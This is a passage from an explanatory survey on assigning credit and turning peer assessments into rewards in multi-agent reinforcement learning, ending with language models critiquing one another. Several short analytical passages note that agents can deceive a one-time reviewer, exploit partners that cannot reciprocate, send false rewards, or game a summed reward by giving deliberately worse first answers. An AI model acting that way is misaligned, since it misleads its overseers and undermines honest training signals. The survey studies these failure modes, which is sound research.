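The Thinker's reward is the team's score minus the score the Solver gets alone, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Thinker therefore earns 1 if its reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, 0 if it made no difference, and −1 if it turned a right answer into a wrong one. The negative reward matters because Li and colleagues found that in some pairings the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker. A shared reward would give the Thinker full credit even when the Solver succeeded despite the Thinker's reasoning. The Solver can't be scored by the same subtraction, because a team without a Solver has no answer to score. It learns instead from a mixture of the team's result and its own solo result.

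The benefits were modest and uneven. With one training algorithm, this credit raised accuracy over that of a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, for the four models tested. With another algorithm, one model gained 1.4 points and another lost 2.6. The method also used more computation because every problem needed extra runs.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trace Is the State* that deleting a message measures the value of having the agent there at all, rather than the value of the message it wrote. A Solver that normally reads a plan may do badly when the plan is blank, so even a mediocre plan looks valuable. More runs don't fix this. The distortion is equal for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it doesn't change which one ranks highest, and training can still favour the better messages. It matters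 more when comparing credit between agents, for example to decide which one was at fault.

Chen and colleagues' own method, C3, keeps the agent and replaces the message. It works in four steps:

1. Record everything that each agent reads and writes during a run.
2. Go back to the point just before the message in question and have the same agent write several alternatives.
3. Let the rest of the team continue from each alternative to the end, several times, and average the final scores.
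4. Subtract the average score of the other alternatives from the score of each one.

For example, suppose an agent writes four alternative plans and the team continues from each plan four times. The plans lead to 4, 2, 1 and 1 correct answers, for average scores of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first plan gets 1 − (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.67. The second gets 0.5 − (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0. The subtracted average excludes the plan's own score, so a good plan doesn't raise the baseline it is compared with.

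Re-running also lets researchers check how accurate a learned critic is, which Foerster and colleagues could not do in StarCraft. Chen and colleagues computed reference rankings for a two-agent team by continuing from each alternative 16 times. Rankings from C3, with only four continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. That is close to the practical ceiling, since two separate sets of 16 continuations agreed at only 0.73. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29, and training it on four times as much data didn't close the gap. The critic can, however, score a message without new runs. A critic for StarCraft moves may also be more accurate than one for free text, but the result is a good reason not to trust an untested critic.

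Training with C3 brought a two-agent team to 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same score and 69.3% for one that uses a critic. That test cut answers off at 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3's improvement over the untrained team was much smaller, at 2.3 points across four sets of problems, compared with 1.2 points for the critic-based method. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic-based method. Each re-run starts partway through, so two plans with four solutions each require 10 messages, while eight full runs require 16.

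Longer teams are harder to assess. Chen and colleagues split each alternative's continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves gave the same ranking. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for the first agent in a two-agent chain but 0.01 for the first agent in a ten-agent chain, where the rankings were essentially random. The noise had about doubled, but the correlation fell mainly because the alternatives barely differed in value. The first agent in the ten-agent chain is a reader, and its exact words made little difference to the final answer. An assessor that finds no credit at the start of a long chain would therefore need many more runs to tell whether the message was unimportant or the effect was too small to detect.

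All of this requires the record to contain everything that affects what happens next. That is realistic for agents that exchange text about a maths problem, and may be for a coding agent in a sealed test environment. It isn't realistic for an agent that has sent an email or changed a live database, because restoring the text doesn't undo those actions.

### Effects on the assessor's own prospects

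The difference reward and COMA both start from a score for the whole team. In a social dilemma there may be no such score, and agents may be unable to see each other's rewards. But each agent can see its own reward and use that reward to judge how another agent's action affected it.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built agents that do this with a "niceness network". The network takes in the actor's situation and action but learns from the assessor's rewards. It produces two estimates of the assessor's total future reward, one that takes the actor's latest action into account and one based only on the situation the actor was in:

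niceness = assessor's expected reward given the actor's action − assessor's expected reward before the action

The assessor keeps a running total of the actor's niceness, in which older actions count for less, and another of its own. It then loses reward in proportion to the squared difference between the two, so it does best by being about as helpful or harmful as the actor has been. This is a version of tit for tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move in the prisoner's dilemma, for games that don't label any move as cooperation. Hostallero and colleagues' agents send a similar number to the actor, but here the actor can learn of the assessment only from the assessor's behaviour.

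Eccles and colleagues tested the method in a game called Coins, where two agents move around a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Nobody labelled the harmful pick-ups for the network. After training, it gave an average niceness of −0.35 to taking a coin of the other agent's colour, and almost exactly 0 to taking one's own coin or no coin.

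They also tried two five-player games, each with one selfish learner and four reciprocating agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns nothing. Selfish agents clean too little. With reciprocating partners, the selfish learner began making regular trips to the river, and several of the others followed. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and never return to a patch that agents have stripped bare. The sustainability score is how far through the game the average apple was picked, so steady harvesting would score 0.5. Selfish groups scored 0.1, and groups with reciprocating agents did better.

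The selfish learner cooperated because doing so increased its own reward. When Eccles and colleagues took a cooperative learner from Cleanup and continued training several copies of it together, without any reciprocating partners, cleaning and total reward quickly fell. Agents that imitated the learner's moves without matching its niceness did no better than selfish ones. In Coins, the niceness network achieved less cooperation than an earlier method that switches between a fully cooperative and a fully selfish strategy, which achieved almost complete cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think the other agent can learn more easily from the earlier method's sharper response.

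Niceness can mislead in the same way as COMA's advantage, because it is measured against what the actor usually does. Suppose an agent standing next to its partner's coin takes it 90% of the time, at a cost of 2 to the partner. The partner already expects to lose 1.8, so another theft scores only −0.2, while leaving the coin alone once scores +1.8. This may partly explain why taking the wrong coin scored only −0.35 in the experiment, since the network was already giving negative scores to moves that brought the actor closer to that coin.

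The method also works only if the assessor can see the actor's situation and actions. The assessor judges its own niceness with the network it trained on the actor's behaviour, so the two agents need the same abilities and payoffs. If the assessor does something the actor almost never does, the estimate for that action is unreliable. Eccles and colleagues therefore penalised the assessor for unusual actions, which made cooperation more consistent.

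### Social influence

An agent's action can also change what other agents do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by comparing two sets of probabilities for another agent's next action. One is conditional on what the actor did, and the other is an average over everything the actor might have done:

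influence = Σ P(b | actor's action) × ln [P(b | actor's action) / P(b)]

The sum runs over the other agent's possible actions b, and P(b) is the average probability of b. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the actor's choice makes no difference, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. If there are several other agents, the actor's total influence is the sum over all of them.

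Suppose an actor at a junction points left or right, each half of the time, and a second agent follows the direction 90% of the time. Overall, the second agent goes left half the time. When the actor points left, that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the influence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Pointing right has the same influence. If the only exit is on the left, pointing left usually saves the second agent and pointing right usually traps it, but both actions get the same score because influence measures only how much an action changes behaviour, not whether the change is good.

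Jaques and colleagues nevertheless found that rewarding agents for their own influence often led to cooperation. They tested three versions in Cleanup and Harvest with five agents. In the first, agents could look up the others' policies. In the second, they influenced each other through messages. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others by watching them. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

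| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent learners | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method in which agents see each other's rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, using the others' actual policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the ordinary learners, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The totals for Harvest also leave out runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. Those groups scored very well because one fewer agent was depleting the supply.

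In Cleanup, one agent became influential by moving only when it was going after an apple. The others could tell from its movement that there was an apple they couldn't see, so it was useful to pay attention. In a separate test, one agent could either eat from an endless supply of apples or first let another agent out of a box. An ordinary learner never opened the box, while an agent rewarded for influence did so in 88% of runs. Opening the box helped the trapped agent, but the reward was for changing that agent's behaviour, so locking a free agent in a box could be rewarded too.

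Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative, but argue that messages are safer than actions. A listener that learns only from its own reward can ignore a message, so over time it should respond only to messages that help it. Consistent with this, agents that were influenced more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But the argument relies on the agents meeting repeatedly, so that listeners can learn to ignore a liar, and an agent that needs to deceive a reviewer only once does not have that reason to be honest.

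Influence is more useful to an assessor as a preliminary check. Chen and colleagues use a related measure to test whether later agents in a team respond to an earlier agent's message at all. If they ignore it, the message has no effect to credit, and re-runs are unnecessary.

### Comparing the four measures

| Measure | Information required | Cost | Effect of a wrong model of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
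| Difference reward | The team's score, and a way to work it out with one action changed | One recalculation or re-run per agent | None if the score depends only on actions already taken. Otherwise the re-run may go differently from how the real agents would have behaved |
| COMA's baseline | The joint action, the actor's action probabilities, and usually the full state during training | Training a central critic, after which each judgement is cheap | The critic misjudges the alternatives, and nothing in the run reveals the error |
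| Niceness | The actor's situation and actions, and the assessor's own rewards | Training two estimates, after which each judgement is cheap | The assessor blames or credits the actor too much or too little, especially for rare actions |
| Social influence | The agents' actions, and a prediction of how others would have responded to different ones | Training a predictive model, then one prediction per alternative action | The whole measure is a prediction about other agents, so any error goes straight into the credit |

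Jaques and colleagues counted an agent's influence only on other agents it could see, because predictions about agents out of view were less accurate.

Which measure is practical depends largely on who the assessor is. A developer who controls the whole team can re-run it or train a central critic. A teammate that sees only its own rewards and its neighbours' behaviour can't do either, but it can estimate niceness. That estimate reflects only the assessor's own interests, so an action that helps the assessor at everyone else's expense counts as nice.

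COMA's critic and the niceness network both estimate what will follow if all the agents keep behaving as they do now, so both have to keep learning as the agents change. C3 is less affected because it re-runs the current agents each time. Re-running every decision may take too much compute in a large system, but a developer can re-run a sample of decisions and check whether a measure that needs less compute gives the same ranking.

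## Turning peer assessments into rewards for learning agents

Even an accurate assessment of an action's harm won't change the actor's behavior unless it reaches the actor's learning process. The most direct route is reward reshaping, which adds a term to the actor's reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent would learn to cooperate if enough of the harm its defection does to its partner were subtracted from its own reward.

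A designer could instead give every agent the sum of everyone's rewards. Hostallero and colleagues argue against this, partly because agents struggle to tell how their own actions affected the total. Designers may also give agents different rewards so that each focuses on its own task, and adding the rewards together blurs those priorities. Their method, PED-DQN (Peer Evaluation-based Dual DQN), keeps each agent's own reward and adds evaluations from the agents around it.

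### Two networks in each agent

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that takes in what an agent observes and estimates the value of each action it could take. Every agent in PED-DQN has two of them. The mission network learns only from the rewards of the agent's own task, so it estimates how well that task is going. The action network learns from the reshaped reward, and the agent uses it to choose its moves. Each step of training works as follows:

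1. All the agents act, and each receives its own reward.
2. Each agent uses its mission network to calculate a peer evaluation signal, z, and sends it to its peers.
3. Each agent averages the signals it receives.
4. Each agent trains its action network on the reshaped reward.

The two formulas are:

z = reward received + γ × value of the next situation − value expected from the action taken

reshaped reward = own reward + β × average signal from peers

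The weight β sets how much an agent's peers matter to it. At β = 0 it is an ordinary independent learner.

The signal compares the result with what the sender expected from its own action, which partly removes the effect of the sender's choices from the evaluation. For example, a warehouse robot that takes a slow route expects a late delivery, so it doesn't rate its neighbours lower when one occurs.

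The action network trains only on ordinary rewards during a warm-up period. The mission network also learns faster than the action network, so its estimates can keep up as the agents' behaviour changes.

### The prisoner's dilemma after reshaping

Hostallero and colleagues trained two agents on the prisoner's dilemma and recorded the rewards they were learning from at the end. These are the first agent's rewards:

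| First agent's move | Partner cooperates, original | Partner cooperates, reshaped | Partner defects, original | Partner defects, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3.11 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Defect | 4 | 1.11 | 1 | −1.90 |

Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1.11 instead of 4, while mutual cooperation still earns about 3. Cooperating earns 2 more than defecting, whatever the partner does. The agents preferred defection early in training and then switched to cooperation.

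In effect, the first agent gets a bonus of about 0.1 for cooperating and a penalty of about 2.9 for defecting. Both numbers follow from the formula. Suppose the partner has learned that the first agent cooperates with probability p. When the partner cooperates, it expects 3p and receives 3 if the first agent cooperated or 0 if it defected, so its signal is 3 − 3p or −3p. When the partner defects, it expects 3p + 1 and receives 4 or 1, which gives the same two signals. With β = 1 and p ≈ 0.96, the signals are roughly 0.1 and −2.9.

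The two signals always differ by 3, which is the harm that a defection does. The partner's expectations shift both signals by the same amount, so, like COMA's baseline, they don't affect which action is better. Cooperating lowers the first agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its signal by 3, so the agent does better by cooperating if the signal's weight, β, is greater than one third.

### Resource sharing and pursuit

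Hostallero and colleagues also tried two larger tasks. In the first, eight agents sit in a circle, each with some gems and a target number of gems. An agent can give gems to its neighbours and accept or refuse gems from them. The sender and the receiver each lose 1 unit of reward per gem transferred, and an agent also loses reward for being far from its target. Gems sometimes have to pass through an agent that is already at its target, and that agent then loses reward on transfers that help only others.

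PED-DQN earned the highest total reward. Independent learners had no reason to let gems through once they had met their own targets. Agents trained with QMIX, which trains the whole team on a shared reward using a central network, concentrated on meeting the targets and neglected the reward lost through transfers. A version in which agents sent each other their immediate rewards instead of evaluations got worse after the first quarter of training. Accepting a gem lowers an agent's reward immediately and may bring a benefit only later, which the immediate reward doesn't include.

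The two main settings were also tested on this task. Performance improved as β rose from 0 to 1, and raising it to 1.5 made no significant difference. Agents did best when they exchanged signals with their immediate neighbours on both sides. They did worse when they heard only from the left-hand neighbour, because this excluded half of the agents they affected. Hearing from agents two places away also hurt performance, because those signals often reflected something that another agent had done.

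In the second task, predators on a small grid hunt prey, and at least three must surround an animal to capture it. Moving uses energy. At the end, each predator earns a shared reward for captures and a personal one for the energy it has left. The results depended on how these two rewards combined:

- When the best policy was to hunt while saving some energy, QMIX hunted too much. Independent learners did surprisingly well by saving energy and capturing prey that came close.
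- When the choice was between hunting hard and staying still, PED-DQN and QMIX learned to hunt, while independent learners stayed still.
- When hunting paid best but a half-hearted attempt paid less than staying still, PED-DQN learned to hunt hard and QMIX settled for a compromise.

PED-DQN did fairly well in all three, but the first shows that agents with partly shared goals don't always need peer evaluations. Each result comes from only five or six training runs.

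The second network mattered in the hunt-or-stay-still version, where agents with a single network for both jobs learned to save their own energy. A single network learns from reshaped rewards, which include the evaluations the agent has received, so those evaluations influence the ones it sends. If one agent misjudges another early in training, the mistake can spread between agents and persist to the end. A separate mission network prevents this because it never receives peers' evaluations.

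Hostallero and colleagues do not prove that training will converge. In the third version of the pursuit task, the signals faded towards zero, which they take as evidence that the agents reshape their rewards only as much as they need to. This is weak evidence by itself, because signals average zero whenever things go as the senders expect. Two agents that had settled on mutual defection would also send signals of about zero. The captures and the high total reward are better evidence that the agents had settled on a good outcome.

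### Learning what to pay another agent

In PED-DQN, an agent reports how it fared but doesn't control how much the report counts. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents LIO, a method in which an agent decides for itself what reward to offer other agents to get behaviour that benefits it.

Their main example is a game called Escape Room. An agent earns a reward of 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever. An agent that moves to the lever loses 1 and earns nothing, so no selfish agent will do it. An agent that wants to leave could give the other agent 2 of its reward for pulling the lever and still keep 8.

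Agents often fail to learn when to reward their peers if "give a reward" is simply added to their list of actions and they are trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes many games, so the giver sees no benefit within the current game.

LIO therefore separates paying from acting. Besides its policy, each agent has an incentive function, a network that looks at what the others just did and decides how much to pay each of them. Training alternates between two steps:

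1. The agents play a game. Each recipient adds the incentives it received to its own reward and updates its policy.
2. The agents play again with their updated policies. Each giver then adjusts its incentive function to increase the reward it earns from the second game, minus a charge for what it paid out in the first.

To know which way to adjust, the giver needs the effect of a slightly larger payment on its own future reward. It gets this from the chain rule of calculus:

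effect of payment on giver's reward = effect of payment on recipient's policy × effect of recipient's policy on giver's reward

The giver can calculate the first factor because the recipient's update is a known formula that includes the reward from the giver. It estimates the second factor from the new game. The giver thus differentiates its own return through the recipient's learning step.

Yang and colleagues work this out exactly for a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents get −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Cooperating always costs the recipient 1, so the recipient becomes more likely to cooperate if

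payment for cooperating − payment for defecting > 1

The recipient's cooperation adds 2 to the giver's payoff, whichever move the giver makes. The giver's update therefore always raises the reward for cooperating and lowers the reward for defecting. The difference between the two rewards eventually exceeds 1. Because each agent both gives and receives rewards, both end up cooperating. The proof leaves out any penalty for giving rewards, and the experiments on this game also set that penalty to zero.

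In 20 runs of Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible total, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals, and learners with an added "give a reward" action succeeded only sometimes. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans the river, one of two LIO agents became a full-time cleaner, while the other collected nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. Their combined score was close to that of a centrally trained team.

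The harvester got worse at assessing the cleaner's actions once the cleaner was reliable. Yang and colleagues tested the harvester at intervals with scripted partners. Up to 35,000 games, it rewarded cleaning waste much more than aiming at waste and missing. After 40,000, it rewarded misses as well, probably because its real partner no longer missed and it had no recent examples to learn from. Results from Escape Room suggest that agents can retain the distinction if they still occasionally try other actions.

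### The cost of giving, and who gains

The penalty for giving rewards was hard to set. If it is too high, the giver cuts its rewards to zero before anyone has had time to learn from them, since the penalty is immediate and the benefit comes later. If it is zero, the giver may hand out rewards that achieve nothing useful. In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 0.0001, so a harvester that gave a cleaner a reward of 2 lost only 0.0002. In Escape Room, the giver lost the full amount but learned from that loss at a tenth of the speed at which it learned from the benefit. These are reasonable ways to get learning started, but they make the results less informative about agents that would have to give up something scarce to reward each other.

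LIO agents also did well at the expense of partners that couldn't reward them in return. When an LIO agent played the prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and then defected. The pair's total reward was about −3, compared with −2 for two LIO agents. In an uneven version of Escape Room, where only one agent could use the door, the ordinary learner that pulled the lever had a negative average reward even with the incentives it received. Once early incentives had made pulling the lever a habit, the LIO agent no longer had to compensate the learner fully. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent this exploitation, and note that a more capable recipient might refuse some incentives.

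### Simple gifts

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier tried the simpler approach of adding a gift to each agent's list of actions. Ten agents played Harvest, in which apples stop growing back where agents have picked too many. An agent could fire a beam that shared a gift of 1 equally among the other agents in range. It could also fire a tagging beam, which removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. They compared three ways to pay for gifts:

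- In the zero-sum version, the giver lost as much as it gave.
- With a fixed budget, each agent could give away 40 per game at no cost to itself.
- With a replenishable budget, an agent earned 1 to give away for every two apples it picked.

Agents without gifts collapsed from about game 1,500 to game 3,500 of training, stripping the orchard bare. They recovered by tagging one another often enough to keep the number of pickers down. Both budget versions collapsed in the same way. Only the zero-sum agents avoided the collapse, and they reached their final performance nearly 2,000 games earlier.

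The zero-sum agents probably avoided collapse mainly because of an accident of training, rather than because gifts that reduce the giver's reward are more sincere. Early on, the agents acted at random, so they often gave gifts by mistake and lost reward whenever another agent was in range. Tagging the other agent prevented this, so the zero-sum agents learned to aim the tagging beam before overpicking began. During the period when the others collapsed, they fired it about a quarter as often as agents without gifts but hit more often.

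Gifts may have had some effect of their own. When Lupu and Precup switched off both beams and tested the agents at different stages, the zero-sum agents had become greedy more slowly than the others. Lupu and Precup attribute this to gifts that encouraged restraint. But all the agents eventually became greedy and almost stopped giving. A selfish agent does better by accepting gifts and giving none, and these agents couldn't tell each other apart, so they couldn't withhold gifts specifically from one that never gave any.

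### Reputations that scale a reward

Reputation lets agents treat each other differently without paying anything. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a method called LR2. They placed 400 agents on a grid, and each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. After every round, each agent gave each neighbour a score from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation was a running average of the scores it received, and it determined how much of the agent's reward counted in training:

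reshaped reward = game reward × (β + (1 − β) × reputation)

The weight β has the opposite meaning here from its meaning in PED-DQN, since β = 1 makes an agent fully selfish.

The agents learn for themselves what deserves a good score, much as LIO agents learn to reward others. Each agent waits for its neighbours to learn from its scores, then adjusts its scoring according to how well it does against them. It is also penalised for disagreeing with the other agents that assess its neighbours. A small penalty worked best, and one as large as the reward sometimes gave the worst results.

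An example shows what the formula can and can't do. Suppose mutual cooperation earns 1, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 1.3 and a lone cooperator −0.33. Let β be 0.6, and suppose that cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0. An agent with four neighbours then learns from these totals:

| Neighbours that cooperate | Total for cooperating | Total for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.12 |
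| 3 | 2.67 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.78 |

Reputation makes cooperation worthwhile for an agent surrounded by cooperators, but not for one with two or more defecting neighbours. It multiplies the agent's reward by a positive number, so an exploited agent still takes a loss even with a perfect reputation. PED-DQN adds to the reward instead, so it could also make cooperation the better response to defection.

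The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Cooperation fell at first, while the agents were still learning to score each other, and then spread outwards from clusters of cooperators. With almost the same payoffs as in the example (1.3 and −0.3), 98% of moves were cooperative by the end. Agents that could see reputations but whose rewards didn't depend on them never cooperated in this game, but they cooperated in 95% of moves in a milder version, where the temptation to defect was small.

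How well LR2 works depends on how many agents interact. In another set of runs at a temptation of 1.3, cooperation was 97% with three neighbours, 82% with four and 1% with eight. Clusters can't fully explain the cooperation, because agents that met one or four random opponents each round cooperated almost all the time, though those that met eight never did. Ren and colleagues suggest that the signal becomes too diluted, which is also why PED-DQN agents did worse when they heard from more distant peers.

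### Advice in place of rewards

Peers can also help an agent learn without changing its reward. Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, trained groups of agents that each practised the same task in a separate copy of the environment. At every step, an agent asks the others what they would do in its position, then picks one of their suggestions or its own. No agent's choice affects another's reward, so this method doesn't solve social dilemmas. The agent receiving advice assesses its advisers, since it has to learn whose advice is worth taking.

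This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The agent keeps a trust value for each peer and is more likely to follow peers with higher values. After following a suggestion, it updates that peer's value with

reward received + γ × value of the next situation − value of what the agent would have done alone

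This formula is almost the same as the one for the peer evaluation signal, but here an agent uses it to grade advice it has tried. Derstroff and colleagues combined this grade with two other sources of trust: the agent's own estimate of how good a suggestion looks, and a leaderboard that the whole group shares. An agent's own estimate is least reliable early in training, when the agent most needs help, because the agent may not yet recognise good advice.

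The table gives average reward over all of training, so faster learning also raises the score. The first four tasks involve moving a simulated body, and the last two involve finding a target in a grid.

| Task | Learning alone | Learned trust | Random choice among suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,270 | 9,014 | 9,129 |
| Walker2d | 1,558 | 2,160 | 1,970 |
| Ant | 2,694 | 2,459 | 2,109 |
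| Hopper | 2,059 | 2,123 | 2,483 |
| Room, 21 × 21 | 46 | 72 | 68 |
| Room, 27 × 27 | 32 | 58 | 69 |

Peers clearly helped in both rooms and probably in Walker2d. In the other three tasks, the difference from learning alone was well within the variation between runs. Picking a suggestion at random worked about as well as learning whom to trust, so when all the peers are honest, most of the benefit seems to come from trying a wider range of actions.

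Trust mattered more when the peers differed. In one test, two learners shared a group with a fixed expert and a fixed novice. They learned to follow the expert and avoid the novice, then stopped following the expert when another agent overtook it. In another test, a malicious peer always advised moving away from the target. Following this advice brought no immediate penalty, since the only reward came from reaching the target, but the learners still learned to ignore it and did better than an agent learning alone.

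### When the size of the rewards changes

A reward that one agent offers another must outweigh the temptation to be selfish, and that temptation may change during training. Yang and colleagues capped incentives at 3 in their prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1. If every reward in the game grew tenfold, cooperating would lower it by 10, and no permitted incentive would make up for the loss.

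Altmann and colleagues avoid this with DRIVE, a method whose incentive is a difference between two agents' actual rewards and so scales with them. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends the value of its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average and sends back the difference. In the game with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a persistent defector sends 4, and its victim, which has been averaging 0, returns −4. This lowers the defector's reward to 0 and raises the victim's to 4. With the payoffs swapped, cooperating is the better choice against either move.

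In tests where the rewards grew, shrank, jumped or oscillated during training, DRIVE maintained cooperation, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. LIO maintained cooperation in a four-player version of Coins but lost it in the other games. The tests didn't include PED-DQN. PED-DQN's signals should grow along with the rewards, so the same β should still work, but only after the mission networks have learned the new scale.

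### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What an agent must know about the others | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| PED-DQN | Who its peers are, and the signals they send | The actor, when its peers do worse than expected |
| LIO | Their actions, observations and rewards, and how they learn | The giver, at a price the designer sets |
| Gifting | Whether anyone is in range | The giver in the zero-sum version, and no agent in the budget versions |
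| LR2 | Its neighbours' moves and reputations | The agent with the bad reputation |
| DRIVE | Its neighbours' reported rewards and differences | The agent that did better than its neighbours |
| Peer Learning | What they would do in its position | The learner, when it follows bad advice |

LIO requires the most knowledge. Yang and colleagues built a decentralised version in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour, and it solved Escape Room more slowly. Even this version needs the others' observations and rewards, which is realistic for small programs from one developer but much less so for agents from different companies. An outside planner can sometimes work with less information. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) describes one that adjusts incentives without the agents' private information, but it assumes that the group's costs have a simple bowl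 shape with a single best outcome.

PED-DQN needs little information because the agent that suffered the harm measures it. This also makes it the most natural choice when agents have different tasks and can't observe each other's rewards. Its weakness is that every agent has to accept the reshaping. Suppose one agent in the prisoner's dilemma sets its own β to 0 and always defects. Its honest signals still favour cooperation by 3, so its partner keeps cooperating. The defector earns 4 each round and the partner earns 0, although neither has sent a false signal. LR2 has a similar problem. When 10% of the agents ignored their reputations, cooperation fell from 82% to 35%, and at 30% it disappeared. The reciprocating agents of Eccles and colleagues are safer in this respect because they stop being nice to an agent that exploits them.

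The damage that false signals can do depends on how the recipient combines the signals it receives. PED-DQN averages them, so with eight peers, a single liar has only an eighth of the influence, as does a single honest victim. DRIVE uses the most negative response, so one victim is enough to penalise a defector however large the group is. However, one liar can also penalise an innocent agent, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *PIMbot* that recipients in LIO don't check the rewards they receive, and found that false ones could sharply reduce a group's success. Zero-sum gifts are better protected against flooding, since the sender loses the full value of every false gift.

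Peer Learning handles a dishonest peer best because the learner can try the advice and see what reward it earns. An agent in a social dilemma can't check its peers' complaints this way. It needs their evaluations because its own reward doesn't include the harm it does to them, so that reward can't show whether they are exaggerating. The designer needs another check, such as payments that make truthful reports worthwhile.

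## Training language models on one another's assessments

Most of the agents described so far exchange numbers or suggest moves, but a language model can also explain what is wrong with another model's answer. If the other model uses the critique only to revise that answer, its policy does not change, so developers who want a lasting improvement have to turn the critique into a reward.

One way to train a model on another's assessments is to have the assessor end its critique with a score. The actor writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Another way is to let the actor rewrite its answer after reading the critique, and then score the rewrite. That score can train the critic as well, because a useful critique should lead to a better rewrite. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes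 a code critic trained this way. A second model revises a program in response to the critique, and the critic's reward depends on whether the revised program works when it runs in an isolated test environment, so nobody has to grade the critique itself.

### Rewarding a critic for its partner's improvement

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea in both directions. Two language models work on the same maths problem in three stages:

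1. Each model answers the problem on its own.
2. The models swap answers, and each writes a critique of the other's.
3. Each model rewrites its own answer using the critique it received.

A scoring function grades the first answers and the rewrites. Each model's reward is then

total reward = score of own rewrite + weight × (score of partner's rewrite − score of partner's first answer)

Suppose a model's own rewrite scores 0.8, its partner's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the weight is 0.5. The model earns 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.95. If its critique had misled the partner and lowered the partner's score from 0.7 to 0.4, the model would have earned 0.65.

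Li and colleagues also wanted training to withstand scoring errors. GRPO, a common training method, compares each reward with the average for a group of answers. Suppose four answers should earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, but a scoring error gives the first one 11. The average rises from 0.5 to 3, so the other correct answer now falls below average and training discourages it. Li and colleagues replace the average with an estimate that gives less weight to outliers.

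To test this, they added large random errors to the rewards and compared their method with standard GRPO. They trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each in two pairings. Accuracy on AMC23, a set of competition problems, was 2.5 to 10 percentage points higher than with GRPO, but AMC23 has only 40 problems, so a 10-point gain is four more correct answers. On the much larger MATH500 set, the gain was 0 to 1.6 points.

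In a separate test, Li and colleagues had the two models answer without interacting. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 47.5% accuracy on AMC23 in this version and 60% in the three-stage version. The version without interaction lacks the critiques, the rewriting and the reward for helping, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward for helping contributed.

### Credit that the critic didn't earn

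A critic can get undeserved credit when its partner's first answer is weak. In the example above, the partner improved by 0.3, but it might have reached 0.6 just by trying again. In that case the critique added only 0.1, and a fair total for the critic would be 0.85. But when a partner starts at 0.95, even an excellent critic can earn almost no credit for improvement.

This does little harm when training compares critiques of the same answer. Like COMA's baseline, the score of the partner's first answer doesn't depend on what the critic does, so subtracting it doesn't change which critique earns the most. But when training compares critiques of different answers, a useless comment on an unlucky attempt can earn more than a careful comment on a good one. These errors should even out over many problems, but they slow learning. They are more serious if a developer uses the rewards to choose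 the best critic, since a critic with a weak partner will look better than it is.

Giving each model its own reward also matters. If the two rewards were added together with a weight of 0.5, the total would be 1.5 times each rewrite's score minus half the first answer's score. A pair of models could then earn more by giving worse first answers, even if their rewrites were no better. Under separate rewards, a model gains nothing from its own poor first answer.

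*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) compares critiques more carefully by sampling four for the same first answer and estimating the value of each from five rewrites. It notes that these numbers may be too small for accurate estimates. A developer would also need rewrites made without a critique to find out whether any of the critiques was better than none.

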